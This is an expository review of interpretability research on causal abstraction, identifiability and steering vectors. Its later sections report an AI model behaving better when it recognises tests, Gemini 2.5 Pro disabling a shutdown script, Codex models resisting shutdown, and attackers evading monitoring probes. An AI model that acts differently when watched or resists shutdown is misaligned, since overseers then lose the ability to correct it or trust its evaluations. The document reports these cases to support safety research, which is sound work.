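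When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs. Some methods check only this kind of agreement. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs for inputs close to the one of interest. Geiger and colleagues object that it gives the same explanation for any two networks with identical behaviour, whatever happens inside them. LIME therefore could not distinguish the two circuits above.

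It also matters that an interchange takes its values from real inputs. No input makes H₁ and H₂ both equal 1. If both were forced to 1 while x₃ and x₄ matched, the translation would treat the first pair as matching and the circuit would answer yes. But p would be 2, so Y would be 0.02 and the network would answer no. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore restrict this form of abstraction to values that the network takes on some input. Their claim that the network implements the circuit does not cover arbitrary edits.

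### Variables spread across several units

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂". Its two hidden units are

- H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose H₁ stands for the first input, and copy its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60, into the run on (0, 1). H₂ is 0.94 there, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network answers "false". The algorithm would answer "true", because its first input is now true as well.

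The weights in this example rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden values back, the first coordinate is x₁ and the second is x₂. Copying the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network did contain the variable, spread across both hidden units.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically:

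1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
2. The search starts from a random rotation of that layer's activations.
3. For a base and a source input, it rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and completes the run.
4. It compares the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make a match more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.
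5. After repeating this over many pairs, the researcher measures IIA, preferably on new pairs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the leftover coordinates can hold activity irrelevant to the algorithm's variables. The original method required researchers to find the right number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number during the search.

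Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality and applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to it. They found a rotation under which the network matched the algorithm with 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no grouping of whole units had given an exact match. The restriction to rotations matters because, with no limit on the translation between network and algorithm, almost any network would implement any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to this problem by asking whether a match helps to predict behaviour on new inputs.

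DAS also reached 100% IIA in a second experiment, in which Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as when "dog" becomes "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved exactly like a yes-or-no variable for whether the first word implies the second. When they analyzed the activations further, they found that this subspace broke down into separate representations of the two words, so the model was storing the words there rather than the relation between them. They could not break down the equality network's comparison in this way. A perfect IIA score therefore left open whether a network had computed a relation or had only stored what it needed to compute one later.

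### When a causal role makes something a representation

A variable's place in an algorithm may also help to settle what it represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions from earlier work by Harding for when part of a system represents a property:

- **Information:** it carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it can be wrong about the property.

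In the hand-built network, let x₃ and x₄ stand for two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. H₃ and H₄ are equal exactly when the expressions match, so together they carry information about whether the expressions match. Replacing their values with those for a mismatch changes the answer, so the network uses this information. H₃ and H₄ can also misrepresent whether the expressions match. Both are 0 on the input (1, 1, 1, 1), but if a researcher overwrites them with (0, 1), the network treats two smiling faces as different and wrongly answers no.

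A probe can establish only the first condition. The second requires interventions, and the third provides one of the better arguments for the view. When a network makes a mistake of this kind, the state of H₃ and H₄ can explain the wrong answer, but the faces' expressions alone cannot, because the faces match.

Misrepresentation is harder to identify in a trained network. Suppose a network matches the circuit except on one pair of faces, which it wrongly treats as the same. A more complicated algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network's answer would not count as a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for example if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it. But then whether something counts as a misrepresentation depends partly on which algorithm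 the researcher prefers, and that algorithm may fit the network less closely.

They also assume that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and set aside how those meanings arose. Nothing in the weights makes x₃ a face, since the same network could compare arrows pointing up or down instead. They use the assumed meanings to explain what the variables in between represent, and make no claim about where the inputs came from.

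In the earlier example of a network that stores z₁ + z₂ in one unit, no interchange can show whether the sum is a generating variable or a mixture of two. People who claim only a causal role inside the model can accept this limit, because the network adds the same two numbers either way, and an explanation of the network should not depend on where its inputs came from.

Geiger and colleagues add variables to represent the world when they want to make a claim about it, as in their diagram of the restaurant reviews. The evidence for this added part has to come from outside the network.

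### Looking for hypothesised variables in language models

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests, among other things, how well different methods find such variables in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each task they wrote down an algorithm, and a method scores well if swapping the activations it selects has the effect the algorithm predicts.

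One of the algorithms adds two-digit numbers and uses a variable to carry the one. For 17 + 25 this variable is 1, and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47 it is 0. Copying the 0 into the first sum changes the algorithm's answer to 32. If a language model adds in the same way, copying the matching activations from its run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should make it answer 32 too.

Another task concerns facts about cities. A good method should be able to change the continent a model gives for Paris without changing the country or language.

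DAS learns its own directions for each variable. The benchmark also tests methods that start from a ready-made set of features and learn which of them to swap. These features can be single units, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The simplest method swaps the whole activation vector. For Llama-3.1 8B, *MIB* gives these values of IIA, averaged over layers:

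| Method | Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 75% | 54% |
| Selected single units | 66% | 68% | 47% |
| Selected principal components | 53% | 62% | 37% |
| Selected SAE features | 58% | 64% | 38% |
| Whole activation vector | 46% | 53% | 35% |

DAS did best, as expected, since it is the only method that uses the algorithm to learn its features. More surprisingly, SAE features generally did no better than single units, even though researchers train SAEs specifically to break activations into meaningful parts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a follow-up competition in which the only team to enter this part of the benchmark significantly improved results with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

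Mueller and colleagues tested only cases where the model had answered both the base and the source question correctly. The results therefore describe how models get answers right but not how they make errors, which holders of this view particularly want to explain.

CRL researchers use "causal variables" to mean variables that generated the data. In MIB, the phrase means variables of an algorithm that the researchers have hypothesised, which the model may not use. Mueller and colleagues note that a language model's concepts may have little to do with those a person would use for the same task. When MIB tested methods for finding the carried one in addition, results for the smaller Gemma-2 model were no better than chance, and Llama-3.1 gave only faint signs of success. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may encode it in a non-linear way that the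 methods missed. The scores are evidence only about how these two models add, and don't count against carrying as a way to add.

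## The case for requiring identified variables

When researchers test a network against an algorithm, they choose the algorithm's variables. A perfect score shows that the network contains something that behaves like the chosen variable in the swaps they tried, but another variable might have scored just as well. Researchers in causal representation learning (CRL) also require the variable to be identifiable. On their view, nobody should call a direction in a network's activations "the sentiment variable" before explaining why the evidence favours sentiment over every mixture of sentiment with something else.

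The standard CRL model has hidden variables c = (c₁, …, cₙ) and a mixing function g that turns them into observations, x = g(c). For a photograph, c might contain a lamp's position and brightness, and x the pixels. Researchers observe only x and look for a function that recovers c from it. They accept the variables in any order and at any scale, but not a coordinate that blends brightness with position. If some hidden variables affect others, they also want to recover the causal graph.

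### Why observations alone are not enough

Suppose an autoencoder compresses each observation x with an encoder r and rebuilds it perfectly with a decoder q, so that q(r(x)) = x. For any invertible function a that mixes the coordinates, an encoder that computes a⁻¹(r(x)) and a decoder that applies a and then q also rebuild x perfectly, because a undoes a⁻¹. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a solution with one coordinate for speech and another for music. An equally good solution blends speech and music in both coordinates, so the labels "speech" and "music" may not fit the coordinates learned in another training run.

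Requiring the coordinates to be statistically independent does not solve the problem. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if g can be any nonlinear function, there are always infinitely many ways to express x in independent coordinates. For example, a person's height percentile is independent of their weight percentile among people of the same height, and the two percentiles together determine both height and weight. Starting from weight instead gives a different independent pair. The same construction works for any two continuous measurements, whatever produced them, so independence is not evidence that the coordinates are generating variables.

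In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for methods that try to separate hidden factors without labels. Joshi and colleagues also cite that work for the practical lesson that a low reconstruction error does not show that a model has recovered the right variables. In sparse autoencoders (SAEs), penalising active features rules out many scrambled solutions, but several sparse solutions may reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the penalty alone does not guarantee that the features match single concepts.

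### Interventions on the hidden variables

Experiments can remove some of this ambiguity. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example with two hidden variables and two measurements. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent normal noise terms with variance 1. In a connected model, Z₂ affects Z₁:

- Z₂ = ε₂ and Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁
- X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

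Substituting the first line into the second gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. An unconnected model, in which ε₁ and ε₂ are themselves the hidden variables and neither affects the other, therefore fits the data equally well. X₁ has a variance of 20 in both models. An experiment that cuts the variance of ε₂ to ¼ does not distinguish the models, since the variance of X₁ falls to 8 in both.

Suppose instead that an experimenter cuts the link from Z₂ to Z₁ and lets Z₁ vary on its own with variance 1. If the connected model is right, X₁ becomes −2ε₁ + 2ε₂ and its variance falls to 8. In the unconnected model, no intervention on ε₁ can bring the variance of X₁ below 16, because ε₂ alone contributes that much. An intervention on ε₂ could bring it down to 8, but the covariance of X₁ and X₂ would then be −7. The experiment gives −6, which rules out the unconnected model.

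Squires and colleagues prove that undisturbed data plus one such intervention on each hidden variable are enough to recover the variables, up to order and scale, and their causal graph. In the worst case, none of the interventions can be spared. The proof assumes that

- the hidden variables affect one another linearly, and the mixing function is linear and loses no information
- each intervention acts on a single hidden variable
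- each intervention is "perfect", which means that it removes all influence of the variable's usual causes.

If the interventions only alter that influence, researchers can in general recover which variables lie upstream of which, but not the exact graph.

Squires and colleagues describe an application in which the hidden variables are the internal state of a cell, and each intervention exposes cells to a different small molecule. The assumptions then require each molecule to disrupt one mechanism completely without affecting the others. They do not expect every molecule to do this, and suggest selecting the ones with narrow effects.

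The molecule acts on the cell, which is part of the data-generating process. Patching a network trained on undisturbed cells could not replace this experiment, because the connected and unconnected models would have produced the same network.

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the assumption of linearity. For two hidden variables, they prove that undisturbed data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to identify them, barring certain exact coincidences between the normal and altered mechanisms. For any number of variables, their theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each. Researchers need to know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but not which variable it is.

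This generality requires other assumptions. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, researchers must know how many hidden variables there are, influences must not cancel out, and the two interventions on a variable must give it distributions that differ throughout its range. The result identifies each variable only up to a smooth, invertible rescaling, which can be nonlinear. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that interventional data cannot identify the variables more precisely than this.

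They also tested the two-variable case on simulated data. The model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fitted held-out data best and was the only one that came close to recovering the hidden variables. The simulations had only two measurements and two hidden variables, so they are more a check on the theorem than a test on realistic data.

### Paired observations and auxiliary variables

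Brehmer and colleagues (2022) use more informative data, in which each case is observed before and after an intervention. Anything the intervention does not affect is the same in both observations. If only c₁ changes, a coordinate for c₂ stays the same but a coordinate for c₁ + c₂ changes, so comparing the two observations gives evidence against coordinates that mix variables. Their theorem also relies on perfect interventions on single variables.

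Such pairs are counterfactual, the third rung of Pearl's ladder, because they show what the same case would have looked like under an intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that their own pairs are instead pairs of whole datasets, with no matching between individual observations. Matched observations are hard to get. For example, measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so a biologist can compare treated cells with untreated ones but can't measure the same cell before and after treatment.

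An auxiliary variable is extra information recorded with each observation, such as its time or place, that correlates with changes in the distribution of the hidden variables. Earlier, the sum s and difference d of the network inputs z₁ and z₂ were equally good candidates for the generating variables. That ambiguity depended on z₁ and z₂ having the same variance. Suppose the data come from both day and night, and at night the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4. The covariance of s and d is Var(z₁) − Var(z₂), which is 3 at night. If we assume the hidden variables are independent both by day and by night, we can therefore reject s and d. Any other rotation that mixes z₁ with z₂ fails for the same reason. If both variances had risen to 4, the auxiliary variable would not have helped.

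Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, use a single quantity to analyse many results of this kind, including results that rely on interventions. For hidden variables c under condition a, compared with a baseline condition a₀, they take

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀).

Everything the two conditions share cancels out. For night compared with day, the quantity is ⅜z₁² minus a constant. Any remixing that fits both conditions must preserve this quantity, so the remixing cannot change the size of z₁. Whether variables are identifiable depends on which remixings preserve the quantity for every observed condition and satisfy the model's other assumptions.

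Independence given the auxiliary variable is a strong assumption. As Squires and colleagues point out, it rules out hidden variables that cause one another, which are the ones CRL researchers most want to recover.

| Approach | Data needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, linear (Squires and colleagues) | Undisturbed data and one intervention on each hidden variable | Linear causes and mixing, perfect interventions on single variables |
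| Interventions, nonlinear (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Two interventions on each hidden variable | Smooth, invertible mixing, known number of variables, no cancellation, perfect interventions on single variables |
| Pairs (Brehmer and colleagues) | The same case before and after each intervention | Everything unaffected stays fixed, perfect interventions on single variables |
| Auxiliary variables | A recorded condition, such as time or place | Hidden variables are independent within each condition, and their distributions change enough between conditions |

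### Sparse shift autoencoders

Nobody can go back and intervene on the people who wrote a language model's training text, so *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses differences between texts in place of interventions. It assumes that concepts c generate a text x, and that the model's final-layer activations z for the text's last word or word fragment are a linear function of those concepts, z = Ac.

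Recovering every concept from z may be impossible, since a language could have far more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues therefore pair texts and work with the difference between their activations. One of their pairs describes two picture frames. One frame is pretty, pink, round and matte, and the other is ugly, grey, round and metallic. The shape and the object are the same, so they cancel out and leave three changes. In general, if δ marks a difference between paired texts,

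δz = Aδc,

and only the concepts that change contribute. A sparse shift autoencoder encodes δz in a few coordinates and decodes it again. Its training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting how many coordinates it uses on average. Nobody has to label the concepts or say which ones changed.

Sparsity helps because a limit on active coordinates favours coordinates that each represent one concept. Suppose that a third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third only topic, and a third both by unrelated amounts. With one coordinate for sentiment and one for topic, the average pair needs 1⅓ coordinates. If the coordinates are instead sentiment plus topic and sentiment minus topic, all of these changes move both coordinates, so the average is 2. If only one coordinate is a mixture, the average is 1⅔.

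Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. The decoder supplies a steering vector for each one. Adding that vector to a text's activations gives the activations the model would have computed if the text had differed in that concept alone. The proof requires that the varying concepts have linearly independent directions in the activations, and that their changes are diverse enough that no concept always changes with another. Concepts can still be correlated, and most of them can change in every pair of texts.

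The guarantee fails if sentiment and topic always change together. If they change by unrelated amounts, each pair takes two active values to describe whether the coordinates are separate or mixed, so sparsity is no longer a reason to prefer either. If they always change in the same proportion, the result is worse, because a single blended coordinate describes every pair and is sparser than two separate ones. More pairs of the same kind would not help. The researcher needs some pairs of texts in which only sentiment changes and others in which only topic changes.

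Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues compared their method with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs, and with linear probes trained on concept labels. All three methods used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The scores below measure how well the learned coordinates correlate with the labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
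|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a word | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The largest gain over the SAEs came from correlated concepts, where the theory most clearly predicts a gain. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues could control how many concepts varied in that dataset and in the one on languages. They could not be sure that the assumptions held in the last three rows, where the gains were all much smaller than for correlated concepts. On refusal, the difference between the two methods was well within the variation between training runs. Their method's steering vector for turning English into French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on words for household objects. The SAE vectors did no better on those words than simple baselines.

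The theorem requires researchers to know how many concepts vary, which they rarely do for real text. When Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts, its match with the labels dropped substantially, but its steering became more accurate. This result does not fit the idea that better identification brings better steering.

The guarantee also does not establish that the model uses the concepts identified. It covers concepts that vary across texts and leave a linear trace in the activations. The method could identify such a concept even if later computation did not use that trace, so researchers still have to steer along the direction and observe the output.

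### Three things a claim should name

In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues turn this approach into a general rule for interpretability. (They also report a pilot survey in which roughly half of the published claims could be read as stronger than their evidence.) They want researchers to state the following:

- **The quantity sought.** For the restaurant classifier, this might be the average change in predicted stars when its representation of service takes the value it has for a friendlier waiter.
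- **The interventions allowed.** These could be interchange interventions at one layer, using a given set of reviews.
- **The equivalence class.** This contains every hypothesis that would give the same results. If service and food always improve together in those reviews, a mixture of service and food may belong to the same class as service alone.

How precisely researchers must identify the variables depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification with a linear rule requires the variables only up to an invertible linear transformation, since the rule can adjust for it. Steering may require separating a concept's subspace from those of other concepts, but the coordinates within that subspace can stay mixed. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying individual coordinates.

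The best practical argument for the rule is that it lets researchers predict where a method is likely to fail. Joshi and colleagues cite steering vectors that work poorly on new kinds of text and edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question. Someone who knows that sentiment and topic changed together in every training pair can expect a "sentiment" vector to shift the topic too, and check for this before relying on it. Without such an analysis, a developer has only a list of cases where the vector has worked. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated such predictions prospectively, and most of their examples are failures that others had already found.

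### What a representation affords

Theorems in causal representation learning assume that true hidden variables exist, and in simulations researchers can check their results against them. Joshi and colleagues concede that interpretability researchers have no true concept labels for a language model. They therefore ask what a representation "affords", meaning what an interpreter can discover or do with the available interactions, rather than whether it recovers the true variables.

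They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look the same, weigh the same and feel the same when picked up, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, we can tell whether a model separates sentiment from topic only if we have cases in which one changes and the other does not. On this reading, the variables in a theorem are reference points for stating which distinctions the evidence can settle. The theorem need not describe a unique set of concepts that the world or the model contains.

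This concession makes the view easier to defend but weaker. Suppose sentiment and topic vary separately in one team's texts but always vary together in another's. The first team may identify two variables where the second finds one blend, and each result is correct relative to its team's data. Uniqueness now means that everyone with the same data and assumptions would find the same variables, up to order and scale. To conclude that these variables generated the text, a researcher still needs reason to believe that the assumptions describe how people wrote it.

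### Which actions count as interventions

Even knowing the true generating variables does not tell us which actions in the world would change them. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a dialogue about A and B, the two normal variables whose causal direction observations cannot settle. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she tells Omar that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must also have intervened on A, and asks him to be more careful. When he eventually gets the distribution she predicted, she takes it as proof that she was right.

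No test can count against Sofia's model, because she dismisses every attempt that does not have the effect it predicts. Someone who thought that B causes A could do the same, dismissing every attempt that did not bring the mean of A to 2.5. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when it has the effects that the model predicts, every model that fits the data from the undisturbed system passes every test.

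The obvious repairs conflict with one another. Jørgensen and colleagues list four reasonable conditions for matching actions to interventions:

- An action with the same effects as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
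- An action that creates dependences ruled out by the model's graph does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule that meets all four conditions is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change the distribution. To make a model testable, researchers have to give up one of them. For example, they could count an action as setting B to 5 whenever it makes B equal 5, whatever it does to A. The attempt Sofia dismissed would then have refuted her model.

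Total cholesterol shows why the choice matters outside a dialogue. In a simplified model, LDL and HDL cholesterol vary independently with variance 1, and a heart disease score averages 2 × LDL − HDL. In undisturbed data, the score rises by half a unit on average for each extra unit of total cholesterol. But raising LDL by one unit raises the score by 2, and raising HDL by one unit lowers the score by 1. Both actions raise total cholesterol by one unit, so a causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease fitted to the undisturbed data would wrongly predict a half-unit rise in the score for each.

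Identifiability does not remove the problem. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, A causes B, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is ½. One experiment raises the mean of A to 1, which brings the mean of B to ½. Another cuts B off from A and gives B a mean of 1. If the mixing is linear, these data meet the conditions of Squires and colleagues, so researchers can identify A, B and the arrow between them. Suppose a new action then raises both means to 1 and leaves the covariance at ½. It gives A the same distribution as the first experiment did, so it counts as the same intervention under two of the non-circular rules that Jørgensen and colleagues consider. The identified model therefore predicts a mean of ½ for B, when the actual mean is 1.

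A defender of the model could object that the new action also affected B directly. That is true here, but Sofia made the same objection, so a researcher needs an independent way to tell when it is justified. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that experimental protocols and background knowledge often provide one in established sciences, usually implicitly. They conclude that CRL researchers need assumptions about every action their model is meant to cover, as well as about the experiments they learned from. Yi and colleagues also treat predicting unseen conditions as a separate problem from identifiability, and give extra assumptions under which models that agree on the observed conditions must also agree on new ones.

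CRL's guarantee is more useful if every possible action does affect only one hidden variable. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, in that case, a model of the recovered variables makes valid predictions under the rule used to refute Sofia. The same holds for any reordered or rescaled version of the variables, so they see no sense in which the original version is more causal than the others.

This difficulty is largely absent in trained networks. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a network's causal graph is known, so it is clear what it means to intervene on an activation. The meaning is unclear, however, when researchers describe an intervention in everyday terms, such as making a language model more honest. A developer could attempt this by training the model on people's ratings of its answers, or by training it to follow written principles. Researchers have no shared standard for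 deciding whether these are the same intervention, or which of the model's other traits should stay fixed.

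## The case that successful control is enough, and the purposes it does not serve

A developer who wants a more honest language model may not care whether two ways of training it count as the same intervention, as long as one of them works. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a general version of this attitude in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks.

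The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help make future AI systems safe, and then picks a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would make the team more confident of progress towards the goal. The team judges a method by its results on the task, so the method doesn't have to find a unique mechanism in the model or variables that match the world.

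### Control without much understanding

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this "evaluation awareness", made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The researchers had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model.

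Sometimes researchers don't need to edit the network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was failing to reconcile two instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

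The pragmatic view still allows research aimed at understanding, because a proxy task can involve testing a prediction. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and researchers can check whether it does. The Google DeepMind team objects to judging progress by measures with no clear link to a goal. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and believes it would have learned faster by testing them on tasks than by trying to lower their reconstruction error.

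### Two explanations of one success

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal.

The Sonnet result has at least two possible explanations. Subtracting the vector may have stopped the model from recognising the tests, so that it behaved as it would in ordinary use. Or the vector may also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case the edit itself caused the bad behaviour. The Google DeepMind team considers the second explanation unlikely here but important to check. This could be checked by subtracting the vector in conversations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. Misbehaviour should increase if the second explanation is right, and change little if the first is.

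Under either explanation, the steering changed the model's behaviour. But Anthropic was auditing the model before release, so it needed to use the steering results to predict how the unedited model would behave when nobody was testing it.

A pragmatist can answer that researchers should test the prediction too. The Google DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. It advises researchers to keep asking what would happen on different data. Researchers who can sample the situations they care about can measure performance there without needing a theorem.

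This answer is weaker when the goal concerns future models, which the team says researchers can rarely study directly. The shutdown fix did not fully work even on other existing models. In follow-up work the team reports, Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the added instruction.

Identifiability theorems don't remove this difficulty, because their assumptions also have to hold in situations nobody has observed, but researchers can use the theorems to work out what to check as new situations arise.

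### Steering that works on average

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. In each question, one answer showed a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other did not.

1. They recorded the model's activations at each of the two answers, subtracted one set from the other, and averaged the differences over the training questions. This average was the steering vector.
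2. On new questions, they added the vector to the activations at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5.
3. They fitted a line to the model's preference for the trait answer at each strength. They called the slope "steerability". A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

Steerability varied widely from question to question. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which would not be visible in the dataset average. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the trait answer, but the vector still worked better with A in some datasets and with B in others.

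They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the new ones (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though steering was weaker on average. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and two models that are now old.

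More recent work has examined whether a steering vector's effect is specific to the concept it is named after. Researchers often compare a steering vector with random directions, but these are a weak baseline because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything of interest. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a vector to reduce sycophancy in the model Qwen3-14B and compared it with 960 other vectors. They scaled all the vectors to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

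None of the 320 random directions had as large an average effect as the original vector, and neither did any of the 320 drawn from the directions along which activations vary most. The last 320 were built from the same pairs of answers as the original, with a coin toss deciding which answer in each pair to subtract from the other. Four of these had a larger effect, so the original vector failed a strict test that Luo and colleagues had registered in advance. But all four pointed in much the same direction as the original, so their larger effects are weak evidence that it lacks specificity. The original vector also moved at least seven of the 128 questions the wrong way, and it did not produce an accuracy gain that carried over to independent data.

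Researchers can partly predict such failures without identifying any variables. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that, across several model families, steering vectors tend to work better when the activations for the two kinds of answer are well separated. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failures into four types. The most common type, in which the activations for a prompt already pointed away from the steering direction, made up 30–90% of failures depending on the kind of task. These findings support the pragmatic view, because the best practical argument for identifiability was that it would let researchers predict when a method will fail.

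### Probes on unfamiliar text

Probes face the same problem when the text changes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks on activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used the raw activations, and others used only the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. If each feature represents a single concept, a probe built from a few of them might be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in its training data.

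For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also prepared test sets that differed from the training data, for example by translating some prompts into other languages or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes on these sets. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and an SAE feature that seemed to respond to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French prompts its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French translation of the phrase at all.

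Joshi and colleagues call this a failure of identification. In English sentences, mentions of living rooms and the words "living room" occur together, so no score on those sentences could show which one the feature tracked. That explains why the feature could fail in French, but not why SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes, which learned from the same English sentences and had no guarantee of identification either.

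The Google DeepMind team draws the opposite lesson from such results. It had predicted that SAE probes would generalise better. They did not, which helped persuade the team to give SAEs a lower priority. On this reading, the proxy task was useful because it exposed a disappointing method.

Engineers can also repair a probe for a change in its inputs that they anticipate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and training directly on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much. One solution was to score a prompt by its most suspicious parts instead of a weighted average, which can dilute a short harmful passage. Together with more varied training data, such changes made the best probes about as accurate as a full language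 model used as a classifier, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The results informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini. However, these changes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence by choosing inputs that the engineers did not anticipate.

Other results vary with the task. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of maths problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another. A method that describes activations relative to a fixed set of examples raised this to 0.75 but made almost no difference to probes for harmful content. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model mixes up which details in its prompt belong together. In all six models tested, a probe trained once detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, even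 with new vocabulary or distracting text.

### What each purpose requires

Whether successful control is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the result.

| Purpose | What has to be true | Evidence that can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Changing behaviour on known inputs | The edit has the intended effect on those inputs, without unacceptable side effects | Measurements on those inputs |
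| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Whatever made the method work on the tested inputs is also present in the new ones | Tests on a sample of the new inputs, or assumptions that rule out rival explanations |
| Learning about the world from a model | Something the model uses reflects the process that generated its data | New observations of the world or experiments on it |

The pragmatic view is right about the first row. It can also work for the second row when researchers can obtain representative new inputs. No amount of success with a model is enough for the third row.

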